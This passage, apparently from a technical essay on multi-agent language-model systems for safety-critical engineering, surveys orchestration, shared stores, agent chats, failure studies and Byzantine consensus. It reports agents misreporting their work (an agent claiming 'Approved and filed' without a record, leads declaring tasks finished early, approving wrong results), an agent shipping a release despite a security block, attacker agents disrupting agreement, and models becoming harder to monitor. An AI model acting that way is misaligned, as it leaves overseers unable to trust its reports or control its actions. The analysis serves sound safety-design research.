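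1. The manager splits the task. It writes a plan in ordinary language: revise the requirement, find the valve's closing time, recalculate the peak pressure, change the code, test it.
2. It picks an agent for the first part and writes the instructions. The wording matters, because "find the closing time" and "confirm that the valve closes in one second" may well produce different answers.
3. It reads the result and updates a progress ledger, a record of what is finished and whether the team is still getting anywhere.
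4. It chooses the next step. This can be another agent, a repeated request or, after several rounds without progress, a new plan.
5. It stops when it judges the task complete, and writes the final answer.

A model generates each of these steps, and they can differ from run to run. Ordinary code sets only the limits, which in Microsoft's sample are ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. If the manager calls one of four agents per round and may stop after any of the ten, it can produce about 1.4 million sequences of calls. The ordering rules described earlier allowed only two sequences for the same four agents. The limits ensure that the run ends, but the manager can still have the code changed before anyone has analysed the hazards, or skip the tests.

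In a code-driven orchestrator, a program fixes the steps and calls a language model only inside them. Microsoft's developer documentation recommends this when the process has rules, such as when a document must always go through drafting, review and approval in that order. For the pressure vessel, the program would call the requirements agent, then the hazards agent, then the code and tests agents. It would require the hazards and tests agents to enter the closing time in a numeric field. If one entered 1 and the other 2, the program would detect the mismatch with a single comparison, stop the run and alert the engineer. A language model acting as the manager might also notice the discrepancy, but there would be no guarantee.

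The drawback is that the program has no step for handling the manufacturer's letter about slow valves. A designer can add a step in which a model reads new documents and judges whether they invalidate an earlier result. If it judges that they do, the program returns to the hazard analysis, at most twice. The model then influences the route again, but only by choosing between two branches that the designer has already examined.

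A middle course is to have a model write the orchestration program. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, the model normally decides turn by turn what to assign next, but in a "workflow" it writes a script that a separate program runs. People can read the script before it runs and reuse it, so they can check the order of the steps once instead of relying on the model to get it right each time. They still have to look for branches that depend on a model. One common pattern in Anthropic's *A harness for every task* uses a classifier agent to identify the type of task and send it to different agents accordingly. If the agent misclassifies a task, the task goes down the wrong branch even if the script has no errors.

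*A Modular Framework for Scalable and Auditable LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Alam, 2026), a master's thesis with a supervisor from Siemens Energy, applied explicit control flow to industrial documents. In one case study, specialised agents interpreted the requirements for a methanol factory and produced an assessment report. In the other, agents diagnosed faults in a terminal management system and drafted emails about them, which the software sent only after a person approved them. The two case studies show that such a design is workable, but they cannot show how often it prevents errors.

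### How the centre fails

If the orchestrator crashes, all the work stops. On a railway that is usually safe, because signals default to red and trains wait, but a plant in the middle of a reaction may have no safe state to stop in. The usual remedy is to save the state of the run at checkpoints and let a standby take over from the last one. The standby may then repeat a command that the first orchestrator had already sent, so every command needs a unique number that lets the receiver ignore duplicates. The first orchestrator may also have been slow rather than crashed, and may still be sending commands. Receivers can guard against this by accepting commands only from the orchestrator that took over most recently. None of this helps if the orchestrator is running but making wrong decisions, since a standby built on the same model is likely to make the same mistakes.

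Overload is harder to notice, because an overloaded language model doesn't necessarily slow down or report an error. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes how the software company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser. In one version of the system, a single lead agent planned, explored, assigned tasks, reviewed code, merged changes and judged whether the work was finished. The agent began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and declare the work finished too early. To remedy this, Cursor let a planner hand parts of its area to sub-planners, which could divide those parts further.

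Cursor also removed an "integrator" agent that had checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. The system then reached about 1,000 saved changes per hour. In return, Lin accepted a small, steady rate of errors, with a clean-up pass before release. That trade-off is sensible for an experimental browser. In the pressure-vessel case, the engineer who signs is the same kind of bottleneck, but a designer cannot remove her, because the signature exists to ensure that nothing goes ahead without it. The designer can still send her fewer and better-prepared requests.

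Splitting the work among sub-planners also makes it more likely that important details will be lost before they reach the lead agent. A lead agent cannot read everything its subordinates read, so they send summaries. Anthropic describes this as a purpose of its research assistant's design, in an account quoted by the software developer Willison. Subagents search in parallel and condense what they find for the lead agent, which means they have to judge what matters. "Peak 11.9 bar, within the limit" is a fair summary of the hazards agent's work, but it omits the one-second closing time on which the result depends. A sub-planner summarises the work again, so the assumption can be lost at either step. Cursor required workers to include concerns, deviations and unexpected findings in their reports. A form with a compulsory field for assumptions goes further, though the worker still has to recognise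 that it has made one. A link to the full calculation lets the orchestrator or the engineer check the result.

The orchestrator's information can also be out of date. The pressure in the vessel may rise by 0.2 bar per second, so a model that takes ten seconds to answer could be acting on a reading that is 2 bar too low, which is twice the margin between the present shut-off setting and the limit. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, lists stale plans and planning that overruns its deadline among the typical failures of systems that plan ahead. The chapter recommends a fast layer for tight control loops with slower reasoning above it, and warns that such hybrids mostly fail because it is unclear which layer has authority. Here the automatic shut-off would act without the orchestrator's approval, and the orchestrator could not overrule it.

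For slower decisions, each piece of information can have a timestamp and an expiry time, and the program can recheck the conditions for an action immediately before it acts. If the expiry time is too long, the agents use old data, and if it is too short, they keep replanning and never finish. Nowaczyk borrows a compromise from classical agents, which keep to a plan while its conditions hold and reconsider it only on specified signals.

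### Blackboards and message pools

The classic shared workspace is the blackboard of Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Separate programs specialised in sounds, syllables, words and phrases. Each program monitored the blackboard for entries it could use and added its own, without calling the other programs directly. For example, a possible syllable might prompt the word program to propose a word. Each entry was a hypothesis with a credibility score, and rival hypotheses about the same stretch of sound could remain on the blackboard until later evidence favoured one.

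Several programs usually had something to contribute at the same moment, so a scheduler estimated which contribution was most promising and ran that program first. The blackboard system therefore still had central control, although the scheduler could choose the next program without interpreting speech or having the whole plan.

MetaGPT, published in 2023, applies a similar idea to language-model agents that write software. The agents play a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, and publish their documents to a shared message pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document it needs and starts once all of them have arrived. Wang and colleagues class these roles as manually designed, and consider such roles poorly adaptable to new tasks. For safety-critical work this rigidity is partly an advantage, because the subscriptions show in advance which agents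 can trigger which others. If the subscriptions contain no loops, a new document triggers a finite series of steps. If the hazards and requirements agents subscribe to each other's documents, they can keep triggering revisions without ever finishing, a condition called livelock, unless somebody caps the number of revisions.

The designer also has to decide who can write to each part of the store. In the pressure-vessel case, only the hazards agent should be able to change the hazard analysis, and only the engineer's account should be able to mark a setting as signed. The store itself has to enforce these permissions because instructions in a prompt can't.

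### When two agents edit at once

Suppose the hazards agent and the code agent both open version 7 of the specification. The hazards agent corrects the closing time from one second to two and saves. The code agent then changes the shut-off setting to 11.5 bar and saves its copy of the whole file, which still has the one-second closing time. This overwrites the hazards agent's correction without any error message. tianpan.co's *Two Writers, One Working Tree* (2026) points out that database designers faced this problem fifty years ago, and lists three solutions: locks, isolation and merging.

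A lock lets only one agent write at a time. Cursor tried this first, with a shared file in which agents of equal rank claimed their tasks. In Lin's first account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, agents held locks too long, forgot to release them, or wrote to the file without one. Twenty agents produced only as much as two or three, because most of them were waiting. More prompting did not help. The models dated from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may handle locks better. The store could also prevent several of these failures by refusing every write without a valid lock and taking the lock back after a set time. Agents would still have to wait, and they could still deadlock when they need two locks at once, such as those for the specification and the simulator. Requiring all agents to take the locks in the same order prevents deadlock, as with the numbered forks.

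A version check lets every agent read and work freely. Each write includes the number of the version it is based on, and the store rejects the write if the document has changed since. The hazards agent's edit creates version 8, so the store rejects the code agent's edit, which is based on version 7, and the code agent has to read the new version and try again. No agent can block the others by holding a lock, but a slow agent's edits may be rejected repeatedly, and each rejection can waste many minutes of a language model's work. Lin found version checks simpler and more robust than locks, but they did not stop agents in the leaderless group from choosing small, safe changes and avoiding the hard tasks.

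In Cursor's final design, each worker had its own copy of the code and merged its changes afterwards. Merging tools typically compare lines of text and report a conflict only when two edits change the same or neighbouring lines. If the closing time and the shut-off setting are on different pages of the specification, these tools accept both edits. The merged document then has a shut-off setting of 11.5 bar and a closing time of two seconds, which gives a peak of 12.1 bar in a vessel with a limit of 12 bar.

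A version check can miss the same kind of error when information is spread over several documents. For example, the hazards agent reads a valve record that gives one second and writes its analysis in a separate file. Meanwhile, somebody corrects the record to two seconds. Both writes succeed because they change different files, and the analysis now uses an outdated figure. To catch this, the store must check the version of everything an agent has read as well as the document it is changing. The analysis would then list "valve record, version 3" among its sources. Ordinary code could mark the analysis as outdated as soon as version 4 appeared and withhold the signature page until the hazards agent redid the calculation.

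## Open conversation between agents

A store can mark the hazard analysis as outdated only if somebody has listed the valve record as one of the analysis's sources, so it misses any source that nobody thought to list. Developers often deal with this by letting the agents talk to one another, so that any of them can raise a point the others have missed.

### How a group chat works

Two software frameworks from 2023 set the pattern for open conversation between agents. The simpler one, CAMEL, pairs two agents. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) describes how a person gives each agent a role, a further agent may make the task more specific, and the pair then work through it in ordinary language. One agent plays a user who gives instructions, and the other plays an assistant who carries them out. They alternate, so nobody has to choose the next speaker. The documentation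 from CAMEL-AI, which maintains the framework, lists the problems that its preset prompts have to overcome: agents swap roles, the assistant repeats an instruction or promises work without doing it, and the exchange can go on forever.

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) lets any number of agents share a chat. A manager program repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's reply and sends it to all the others. An agent can be a language model, a person, a set of tools or a combination of these, so the responsible engineer could join the same chat as the four agents working on the pressure vessel.

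Before each turn, the software gives the chosen agent its own role instructions and the conversation so far, including any results that others have posted. It leaves out the other agents' instructions and any file that nobody has opened in the chat. Because each speaker rereads the whole conversation, the total amount of reading grows with the square of the conversation's length. In a chat of 40 messages with 300 words each, the agents together read about 234,000 words, and with 80 messages they read nearly a million. When a chat becomes longer than a model can take in, the software has to cut or summarise the early part. If it does this separately for each agent, the hazards agent may still have the message about slow valves after the code agent has lost it.

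To open the maintenance log, a language model writes either a request that names a tool and its inputs or a short program, and ordinary software runs it. In AutoGen, a "user proxy" agent runs the request or program and posts the output as the next message. Tools can also enforce rules on the conversation. Wu and colleagues built a chess game in which a separate board agent checked every proposed move and sent illegal ones back. When they removed the board agent and only told the players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the games.

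AutoGen's manager normally uses a language model to choose the next speaker. In a pilot study with 12 hand-made tasks, Wu and colleagues got more successes and fewer model calls when the prompt presented this choice as a role-play than when it only described the task. Microsoft merged AutoGen with another of its frameworks in October 2025, according to the software company Future AGI. In the resulting Agent Framework, developers can pick the next speaker with an ordinary function, such as one that takes the participants in turn. The order of speakers is then as predictable as in a fixed protocol, although the content of the messages is not. Developers can instead appoint a coordinator agent with instructions in English. In an older sample, Microsoft instructs the coordinator to start with the researcher, continue with the writer, and finish only after both "have contributed meaningfully",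 which the coordinator has to judge for itself.

There are two common ways to end a chat. In the first, which CAMEL uses, an agent writes an agreed closing word, and the software checks each message for it. An agent may write the word too early. It may also never write it, so CAMEL-AI advises developers to monitor for infinite loops. The second way is a limit in code, such as the four messages in Microsoft's sample. A limit guarantees that the chat ends, but not that the agents have finished. If four agents speak in turn with a limit of four messages, each speaks at most once and nobody can answer the last one. Most designs therefore need both a closing word and a limit, as well as a rule for tasks that reach the limit unfinished. For a safety-related change, the sensible rule is to send it to a person as unresolved.

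### A question nobody planned for

Suppose the four agents discuss the request to raise the shut-off setting from 11.0 to 11.5 bar. The hazards agent asks why the shut-off trips so often. The tests agent searches the maintenance log and finds that the trips began in the week after a new feed pump was installed. The code agent adds that the controller starts this pump at full speed, which could cause a brief surge in pressure. The agents now propose starting the pump slowly and leaving the setting at 11.0 bar. Even with a valve that takes two seconds to close, the worst peak is then 11.0 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 11.6 bar.

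The fixed order of work would have missed this because its first step, revising the requirement, assumes that the setting has to change. An orchestrating language model might have raised the same question, but it would have had to come up with it alone. In a chat, any of the four agents can raise it, and each has read different documents.

Wu and colleagues found some evidence that having a separate agent check code for safety helps. They compared a single agent that wrote code and checked its safety with a pair that divided the two jobs. On 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, the pair scored 8 per cent higher at identifying unsafe code with GPT-4 and 35 per cent higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gain was much smaller with GPT-4, the stronger model, and both models are now long out of date, so the benefit today could be smaller still.

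Agents also have to start the conversation. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, gave agents a directory of the others they could contact. Many contacted nobody unless the task named the document that another agent held. Some explained that the listed agents had no role in the work, and others wrote their drafts without the missing material. This is discouraging for anyone who adopts open conversation so that agents can ask unplanned questions, because the task description won't include those questions.

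The content of a message also matters. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), agents reported their decisions and how these would change under other conditions. In a simulated supply chain, their total costs were $4,251, compared with $7,300 for agents that exchanged decisions and free-form reasons. The experiments used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with only three to five trials per set-up, but the idea transfers well to the pressure vessel. If an agent reports only "Peak 11.9 bar, within the limit", the other agents have nothing to react to. If it instead reports "Safe at 11.5 bar only if the valve closes within 1.5 seconds", the tests agent can see at once that its two-second figure matters.

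### The MAST study of failures

The best-known study of how groups of language-model agents fail is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, first published in 2025. Its research team ran seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and six expert annotators studied the records of the runs. The annotators started without a list of failures. They described what went wrong, grouped the descriptions and revised the definitions until they could apply them consistently. This produced 14 failure modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the shares of failures from an early version of the study, and the shares in later versions differ somewhat.

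| Category | Share of failures | What it could look like in the pressure-vessel case |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 42% | The code agent changes the setting although its instructions were to wait for the hazard analysis |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | The hazards agent ignores the tests agent's message about a two-second closing time |
| Task verification | 21% | The tests agent approves the new program without trying a slow valve |

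These are shares of the failures the annotators found, so they do not measure how likely a run is to fail. A single run can also contain several failures.

The team reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching judgements and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two annotators match on 94 of 100 judgements and chance would give 50, kappa is 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88. MAST's kappa of 0.88 is high, but its annotators had refined the definitions together. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) condensed MAST into four categories and had three annotators apply them independently after practising. Their kappa for the main category of each failure was 0.62. The two studies used different tasks and versions of kappa, so their results are only roughly comparable, but people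 who did not help to write the definitions probably agree less than 0.88 suggests.

MAST also covers only part of what can go wrong. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of MAST's published records for one kind of error that arises when agents use shared data at the same time, and found none. MAST's records consist of conversations and tool calls, and its categories describe task-level failures. Detecting a correction that was lost because two agents saved the same specification would require a different kind of record. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63 per cent of them belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. However, MAST makes finer distinctions than that paper does about coordination between agents.

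### Failures with newer models

Many of MAST's runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but several 2026 studies have applied MAST's categories to newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, best separated failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94 per cent of failed runs and 50 per cent of successful ones with the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

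*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that could consult a stronger model. Incorrect verification was again one of the two most common errors in failed runs, along with ignoring another agent's input. On software repair, ignored input was a particular problem where something outside the agent decided when to give it advice. If this holds more generally, a rule that every hazard warning must go to the code agent may not achieve much unless it also requires the agent to respond.

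*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates between open models with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 per cent of each group, so they do not explain the difference in outcome. Premature agreement appeared in 71 per cent of the failed debates and 20 per cent of the successful ones. Agents kept a wrong framing of the problem despite discussion in 60 per cent of the failed debates and 8 per cent of the successful ones. A language model assigned these labels without access to the outcomes, but it may have recognised some wrong answers, which would make agreement on them look premature. Giving agents access to documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on questions that require several facts, whereas increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

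Shekkizhar and colleagues tested much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, in more than 2,500 runs. Each agent had its own files and tools and acted for a different person or organisation. The team identified 20 failure modes and found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. If the tests agent in the pressure-vessel case behaved this way, it would recalculate 11.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 11.9 and confirm the result, but never open the log that would contradict the one-second closing time.

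Lead agents also regularly submitted the final result before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Some results listed documents as "not provided" when an agent the lead had never contacted had them. In a software-release task, a security agent found a malicious package and sent a message to block the release, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. A "block" message has no effect unless a mechanism enforces it. Checks worked reliably when the mechanism itself performed them, for example by automatically comparing two sets of results and rejecting any mismatch.

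Four agents working for one plant operator have less reason to mislead each other than a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. But the lack of checking also occurred in the cooperative scenarios. Shekkizhar and colleagues report which failures occur but not how often, so their results cannot show whether stronger models fail less often than the models in MAST.

### An agent workroom for a nuclear plant

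People running a plant have less time to catch such failures than an engineer reviewing a document. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) considers how several language-model agents could support the operators of a nuclear power station. Hildebrandt, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, describes a "workroom" in which agents and people share channels while the state of the plant keeps changing. The agents monitor alarms, look up procedures, summarise discussions and prepare briefings. They do not control anything, and the licensed operators keep all their authority.

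Hildebrandt bases this design argument on earlier research into conversation, teamwork and automation. The paper reports no experiment, so it explains how failures can arise but doesn't show how often they do or how well the proposed remedies work.

Each agent in the workroom has a duty and a limit. The alarm monitor reports alarm changes and their times, but doesn't infer their cause unless someone asks for a hypothesis. The procedure agent finds the conditions for starting a procedure, but must not claim that the plant meets them unless current plant data confirm it. A listening agent extracts commitments and open questions from the operators' conversation without treating them as facts. A coordinator combines these contributions, and a safety reviewer challenges weak or outdated claims.

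People in a control room can hear a colleague's correction while they are still thinking, and can stop halfway through a sentence. A language-model agent works from a snapshot, the text that the software assembled when it called the agent. Suppose the procedure agent receives its text at 10:14:03 and takes 40 seconds to answer. At 10:14:20 an operator takes pump B out of service. At 10:14:43 the agent recommends a procedure that relies on pump B. Its reasoning is consistent with the snapshot but out of date, and nothing in the answer shows this. The agent cannot take the change into account unless the software interrupts it or calls it again.

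Hildebrandt pairs this and five other failures with controls:

| Failure | How it arises | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stale answer | The plant or the discussion changes while an agent is writing | Timestamped evidence, freshness checks, cancellation, warnings |
| Response pile-up | All agents receive the same message and answer at once | Directed addressing, or a moderator that activates agents |
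| Echo loop | Replies trigger more replies with no new need | Pass messages, turn budgets, pauses, checks for completion |
| False consensus | Agents adopt each other's wording without checking the evidence | An adversarial reviewer, tables that link claims to evidence, explicit uncertainty |
| Fragmented picture | Side discussions and summaries drift apart | Regular reconciliation and a combined summary |
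| Authority collision | Agents issue conflicting recommendations | Role limits, a ranking of sources, escalation rules, human decisions |

Pile-ups and echo loops reinforce each other. If an operator asks five agents about an alarm, all five may answer. If each answer then prompts a reply from each of the other four agents, the second round has 20 messages and the third has 80. A turn budget ends the conversation after a set number of messages, which may cut off an important one. With directed addressing, the operator asks only the alarm monitor. This prevents the excess messages but also silences any agent that wasn't asked. In the pressure-vessel case, it could have kept the hazards agent from raising its question about the trips.

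Pass messages can keep such questions possible. The software asks each agent whether it has anything to add, and the agent can pass and give a reason, such as that another agent has already answered or that the question is outside its role. The system logs the pass but doesn't have to let it trigger further replies. Operators can then tell an agent that chose not to answer from one that crashed or never received the message. However, every agent may have a good reason to pass, leaving nobody to handle an alarm that the operators expected one of them to handle.

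Scripted phases impose more order. For a plant disturbance, Hildebrandt suggests moving through phases for recognizing the event, verifying the signal, reviewing relevant procedures, considering competing hypotheses, assessing the burden on operators and giving a final briefing. The script sets who may speak and when a phase is complete, but leaves the content open. After each turn, a fixed rule or a small evaluator decides whether to move on. A language model used as the evaluator may move on before anyone has verified the signal, so a fixed rule is safer for phases that must not be skipped.

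False consensus and fragmented pictures are harder to control because each message can look reasonable. Agents discussing a procedure may assume that a pump is available after agents discussing an alarm have established that it isn't. Regular reconciliation helps only if somebody compares the assumption with the finding. An adversarial reviewer may do so, but it may miss the same errors as the other agents if it runs on the same model. Pitre and colleagues found more failures to recover from errors in teams built on a single model than in mixed teams, which is consistent with this concern.

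Authority collisions arise partly because an agent whose prompt calls it a specialist tends to sound like one, even on questions outside its field. Hildebrandt instead ties authority to the source and age of the evidence. The alarm monitor is authoritative about the alarm list it has just retrieved, but not about why the alarms occurred. Ranking the sources gives the agents a common rule for resolving conflicts, which the two crews at Überlingen lacked. Read-only tools limit the damage when the rule fails, because agents that disagree about a valve cannot move it. For many safety-critical uses, Hildebrandt considers read-only access the most defensible starting point, with all commands left to people.

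More agents bring more messages, summaries and disagreements to manage. For simple questions and answers, Hildebrandt recommends one agent with good tools, which is easier to validate and supervise. Several agents make sense when the work can be divided, for example into parallel streams of information that each need constant attention. The proposed tests include replays of past events, simulated floods of alarms and delayed tool results. Measuring how often agents give stale answers under these conditions, with and without the controls, would provide much of the evidence needed to judge whether the design works.

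### The transcript as a record

Agents in an open conversation write to each other in plain language, and the transcript shows which messages they sent and in what order, but not whether the messages were true. In a contract negotiation run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, one agent reported "Approved and filed" although its lead found no approval record in the expected place. When an agent wrongly states that nobody provided a document, a reader cannot tell from the messages whether it was mistaken or deceptive, and needs logs of what the agent's software did.

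Careful readers of the same record also reach different conclusions. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had experts mark the steps that caused a failure, and notes that they can reasonably disagree because they make different assumptions about what the agents should have done. For *MASIF* (2026), a language model searched records of agent runs for failures in the process, and two people then audited a sample of 45. Together they found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five of these were found by both.

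An agent's explanation in the chat may leave out the reasoning that determined its decision. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A usable record needs more than the messages. Hildebrandt adds tool activity, summaries, passes and human interventions, and wants every tool result to include its source, time, query and scope. An investigator would also need the exact text each agent received before it answered, because only that would show whether the agent had seen the warning about slow valves. In Nowaczyk's example of a diagnosis agent for vehicle power systems, the software keeps structured logs in an audit trail that cannot be altered, so that people can replay an episode later. A replay with language models has to use the recorded answers,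 because running the models again could produce a different conversation.

Even a complete record can be useless to someone who has to act quickly. An operator who returns after forty messages would have to reconstruct the situation from them, which Hildebrandt considers weak supervision. The workroom should let people pause the agents and ask what has changed, what the agents disagree about and which claims rest on current data. The engineer who signs the pressure-vessel change needs a similar summary. A table with one row per claim could show her that the closing time is one second, that the figure comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, and that nobody has compared it with the maintenance log.

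## Reaching agreement, and what agreement proves

The engineer could refuse to sign until all four agents give the same closing time for the valve, but the agents may never agree, or they may agree on the wrong figure. Computer scientists have had exact results about the first problem since 1980. The most useful evidence about the second comes from experiments.

### How many faulty agents a group can tolerate

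An agent with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending misleading messages. Suppose the hazards agent must send the closing time to the code and tests agents, and one of the three has such a fault. The code agent receives "one second" from the hazards agent, but the tests agent reports receiving "two seconds". Either the hazards agent sent different figures or the tests agent is misreporting the one it received, and the code agent cannot tell which.

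With a fourth agent, a simple procedure works. The hazards agent sends its figure to the other three, they tell each other what they received, and each adopts the majority figure (or a default, if there is no majority). If the hazards agent is faulty and sends 1, 2 and 1, all three receivers compare the same three figures and adopt 1. If one receiver is faulty instead, it can corrupt only one of the three figures that each of the other two compares, so both still adopt the figure the hazards agent sent.

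Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that, for *N* agents of which *B* are Byzantine, an algorithm that guarantees agreement exists if and only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1. Four agents can tolerate one Byzantine agent, and seven can tolerate two. The result assumes that every agent can reach every other directly, that messages arrive reliably and on schedule, and that receivers know who sent them (Anand and Pappas, 2026, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*). Exact agreement also takes at least *B* + 1 rounds of messages, which is why the four agents needed two. If some agents can reach each other only through intermediaries, the network must also stay connected after the loss of any 2*B* agents.

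The rule applies to unsigned messages. If agents could sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, the tests agent would have to produce a signed "two seconds" message to support its claim, and three agents would be enough.

### Slow agents and crashed agents

The rule also depends on messages arriving within a known time. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if message delays have no upper limit, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee agreement, even if every agent is honest and at most one can crash. The other agents can't tell whether one that hasn't replied has crashed or is only slow. They may wait forever if they wait for its reply, but if they go ahead without it, it may already have decided differently. Any deterministic algorithm that rules out conflicting decisions therefore has at least one possible run in which the group never decides.

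That run may be very unlikely, and designers can work around it. Some algorithms make random choices to break the stalemate. Paxos and Raft, two protocols that keep copies of a database consistent, never allow conflicting decisions, but they guarantee a decision only once messages start to arrive within a bounded time.

That bound is hard to choose for language models because their speeds differ widely. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports average times per round for three models on competition mathematics, ranging from 6 to 371 seconds. A one-minute limit would treat a working agent as crashed, while a ten-minute limit would delay the whole group whenever an agent did crash.

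Both theorems are about what an algorithm can achieve. With four agents and one fault, a programmer can write a procedure that always reaches agreement, but four language models that have only been told to agree may not follow one. The randomness in their output does not amount to a randomised algorithm either, since nobody designed it to break stalemates.

### Language models in agreement tests

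In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a task with nothing at stake. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round it saw the others' proposals and reasons, made a new proposal and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents had voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counted as a valid consensus only if it ended by vote and all honest agents held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

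In 600 runs with no faulty agents, only 41.6 per cent reached a valid consensus. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Success fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. Most failures were timeouts, a loss of liveness, rather than bad results.

Warning Qwen3-14B in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered success from 75.4 per cent to 59.1 per cent, although there were no malicious agents in either case. Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four real attackers to a group of eight honest agents. The attackers mostly kept the group from finishing and rarely led it to an invalid number. They were weaker than those the theory allows, since each had to send the same message to everybody.

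An ordinary program can solve the version without attackers in one round by having every agent send its number to the others once and then adopt the lowest. The low scores therefore come from leaving small models to find their own procedure.

Larger models have done much better, though on an easier task. In *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), groups of 4 to 16 agents had to agree unanimously on 0 or 1, and either value counted as success. Each agent could message only its neighbours, for a fixed number of rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 69 per cent. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance fell to nearly zero in networks of 100 agents. Today's frontier models are far stronger than any of these, so small groups of them probably agree on simple values almost every time. However, *AgentsNet*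 included no faulty agents, and it reports that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, even when it was wrong.

### Trimming extreme proposals

Agents that must agree on a number can protect themselves by ignoring extreme values. Each agent discards the *B* highest and *B* lowest values it has received and computes its next value from the rest.

Suppose seven agents propose shut-off settings of 0, 10.4, 10.5, 10.6, 10.7, 10.8 and 50 bar, and at most two of them are faulty. The plain mean is 14.7 bar, well above the vessel's limit of 12. Dropping two values at each end leaves 10.5, 10.6 and 10.7, with a mean of 10.6. (Safety filters on the agents' actions, which a later section covers, should stop a setting of 14.7 bar as well.)

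The filter discards 10.4 and 10.8 along with 0 and 50, but every value it keeps lies within the range of the honest proposals. If the filter keeps a faulty value, it has removed two values at or above that one. At most one of these can come from the other faulty agent, so at least one is honest. The same is true of the two values removed from below. Faulty agents can still shift the result within the honest range. If they both propose 10.8 instead of 0 and 50, the trimmed mean rises to 10.7.

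Faulty agents can also send different values to different agents. An agent that receives two zeros computes 10.5 bar, and one that receives two fifties computes 10.7 bar. The honest agents, which started 0.4 bar apart, are now at most 0.2 bar apart. Even in the worst case for seven agents and two faults, each round shrinks the gap by at least a third, so ten rounds bring the honest agents within 0.01 bar of each other.

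Anand and Pappas applied this filter to 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and added increasing numbers of attackers. Without the filter, agreement became less likely as attackers were added, and it often failed in settings where, in theory, a suitable algorithm exists. With the filter, the agents agreed in about 100 per cent of runs. In one set of experiments with two attackers and ten trials per setting, the agents agreed in 10 per cent of trials without the filter and 100 per cent with it. Giving unfiltered agents more rounds did not reliably help.

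The defender doesn't need to know the exact number of attackers. When Anand and Pappas trimmed six values from each end, with at most four attackers present, the agents still agreed in every trial, including those with no attackers. Without filtering, groups with no attackers agreed only 60 per cent of the time. Trimming narrowed the range of proposals each agent saw, so it probably also helped the honest agents to coordinate.

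This result is weaker than it looks. The attackers did not know about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the scale, where the filter removes values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer attacker could stay within the honest range. Each point on their main curve also comes from only 30 trials, and even 30 successes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

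The 100 per cent figure is also not comparable with Berdoz and colleagues' 41.6 per cent, because Anand and Pappas counted a run as successful if all honest agents held the same number in the last round. The agents did not have to vote to stop, and the number did not have to be one of the starting values.

The mathematical guarantee applies to agents that compute their next value by a fixed rule, but in the experiment a language model read the trimmed list and could have proposed anything. For a shut-off setting, it makes more sense to have ordinary code calculate the mean and leave the model to explain its own proposal.

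### When an answer is stable enough to use

Agents that discuss a problem may change their answers after a majority has formed. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents work on a number puzzle whose correct answer is 13. In the first round they answer 17, 17 and 13, so a system that stopped at the first majority would report 17. After the agents read each other's reasoning, the first one corrects its answer, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13.

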